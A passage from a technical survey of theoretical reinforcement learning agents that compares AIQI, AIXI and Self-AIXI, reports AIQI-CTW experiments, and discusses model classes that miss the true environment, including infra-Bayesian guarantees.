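The agent's returns depend on its policy, which depends on its predictions. Adding the true distribution of returns to the class can change those predictions, and therefore the distribution itself. Kim and Lee's main assumption, the grain of truth condition, is that the class contains the distribution of returns that results when the agent uses that class.

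They show that a suitable class exists if its members may consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. No program can act as such an oracle, so a designer cannot build this solution. In any case, a computable AIQI could not be ε-optimal in all computable environments for a small ε, because some computable environment could compute its action probabilities and reward whatever it is less likely to do.

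The oracle does help with environments that contain other learning agents. If several AIQI agents interact and all satisfy the condition, their policies eventually form an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning each policy is within ε of the best response to the others.

### Learning from someone else's behaviour

AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is, so in those cases it can also learn to act optimally from data that another policy generated. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may fail to do so, because it learns how well actions turned out for the policy that took them.

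In a small case of the construction, episodes have two steps and γ = 0.5. Choosing action 1 twice earns a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. Starting with action 1 and then choosing another action earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns 0.27. Suppose the policy that produces the data sometimes starts with action 1 but then repeats it only 13% of the time. Starting with action 1 then earns 0.13 on average, so AIQI prefers to start with another action. AIXI would learn from the same data that choosing action 1 twice earns 1.

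If AIQI chooses its own actions, it can correct this mistake. After starting with action 1 by chance, it learns that repeating the action brings reward, so its later returns from starting with action 1 rise.

### Comparison with Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies, and uses the second to predict its own behaviour. It takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as predicted. It needs a model of the environment but does not need to search for the best plan.

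Kim and Lee object that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They add random moves to the agent and show that their own argument then applies if the agent's classes contain the true environment and its own policy.

| Agent | What it predicts | Searches over plans | What its class must contain | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Observations and rewards | Yes | The true environment | Optimal under its prior, but not even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments |
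| Self-AIXI with random moves | Observations, rewards and its own actions | No | The true environment and its own policy | Strong asymptotic ε-optimality |
| AIQI | Its own returns | No | The true distribution of its own returns | Strong asymptotic ε-optimality |

### Testing a computable AIQI

Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. Given the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward in all three.

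The result mainly shows how much computation planning takes. AIQI-CTW chooses actions much faster because it runs no simulations. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations per move in the two games and 40 in the grid. For nearly optimal play, Veness and colleagues had used 5,000 in rock-paper-scissors, 250 in poker and 500 in the grid. In poker they also needed five million steps of experience, while Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

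The experiment doesn't test AIQI's guarantee either. AIQI-CTW rounded returns to 9 or 13 levels and set N equal to H. In the proof, N = H gives L = 1, so for γ = 0.9 the bound on the value gap is at least 0.9. Kim and Lee say they need N to exceed H only for the proof.

### Adding models while the agent runs

If the model class may be too small, a designer can let the agent extend it. Veness and colleagues point out that two Bayesian mixtures are easy to combine, because α · ξ₁ + (1 − α) · ξ₂ is a mixture over both classes. An agent could use this to add a model at any time. If it gives the correct model a weight of 0.01 at step 10,000, the total expected squared error of its predictions from then on is at most ln 100, or about 4.6.

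*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2024) introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that a human operator can give new models while it is running. The agent keeps an exact Bayesian mixture over the changing set of models and adjusts the weights with a variant of Hedge, an algorithm that shifts weight towards the predictors that have done best. The paper tests it on controlling an epidemic in a network of contacts.

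Under the budget rule, by contrast, the agent works through a fixed list and eventually considers every environment on it. An operator can supply a good model much sooner, but the true environment may never enter the class if nobody thinks of it.

### When the truth is outside the class

Veness and colleagues prove a bound on prediction errors that doesn't assume realizability. For any environment ρ in the class and any number of steps n, the total expected squared difference between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities is at most

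ln(1/w(ρ)) + D_n(μ‖ρ).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the log-probability of the first n observations and rewards under the truth exceeds that under ρ. If this term stays bounded for some ρ in the class, the prediction errors shrink to zero. If it grows in proportion to n, the long-run average error is at most the term's growth per step. For example, if a lever pays out with probability 0.7 and the closest hypothesis in the class gives 0.6, the bound allows a long-run average squared error of 0.022. A mixture that settles on 0.6 has a squared error of 0.02, summed over both outcomes.

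But accurate predictions are not enough for good decisions. Suppose the left lever pays out with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.8, while a light turns on with probability 0.5 at each step. The agent knows the left lever but has only two models of the rest, neither of which is true:

| Model | Right lever pays | Light turns on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 (correct) | 0.9 (wrong) |
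| B | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 (correct) |

At each step, the light shifts the log-odds towards B by 0.51 on average, while each pull of the right lever shifts them towards A by only 0.19. A Bayesian agent therefore comes to believe B and pulls the left lever forever. From then on, B correctly predicts everything the agent observes, but the agent loses 0.2 in expected reward per step.

Optimism doesn't prevent this. With the threshold z = 0.01, an optimist pulls the right lever for about 15 steps on average, then drops A, and then also pulls left forever. Separate laws for the lever and the light would help in this example, because evidence about the light would not count against the law for the lever. In the deterministic case, experience may contradict every environment in the set, which leaves the optimist without a hypothesis.

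### Guarantees for partly specified environments

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism replaces each environment with a set of environments. Each set is a hypothesis Θ that contains every environment fitting a partial description. In the example, one such hypothesis is "the right lever pays out with probability 0.8", which allows any behavior of the light. The true environment belongs to this set, although neither A nor B is true.

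Within each hypothesis, the agent assumes the worst. It can learn which hypotheses hold, and the aim is to guarantee that it eventually does at least as well as

max_π min_{ν ∈ Θ} V(π, ν)

for any hypothesis Θ that contains the truth. The behaviour of the light doesn't affect the reward, so in the example this value is 0.8. As with regret, the agent can achieve this only if it can recover from the mistakes it makes while learning.

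The guarantee is weak if the description leaves out something that affects the reward. A hypothesis that leaves the reward unrestricted on every second step gives no guarantee on those steps. The hypothesis that anything may happen is always true, but gives no guarantee on any step. The designer therefore still needs a partial description that is true and informative, although this is a weaker requirement than a complete model.

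An agent can also meet the guarantee while performing far below the optimum. Like the pessimistic agent described earlier, it may never try the better lever if its hypothesis doesn't rule out that lever being worse.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses are convex sets of probability distributions. An adversary may pick a different distribution from the true set at each step. The paper's upper and lower bounds don't match, and it doesn't address how to compute the agent's decisions efficiently.
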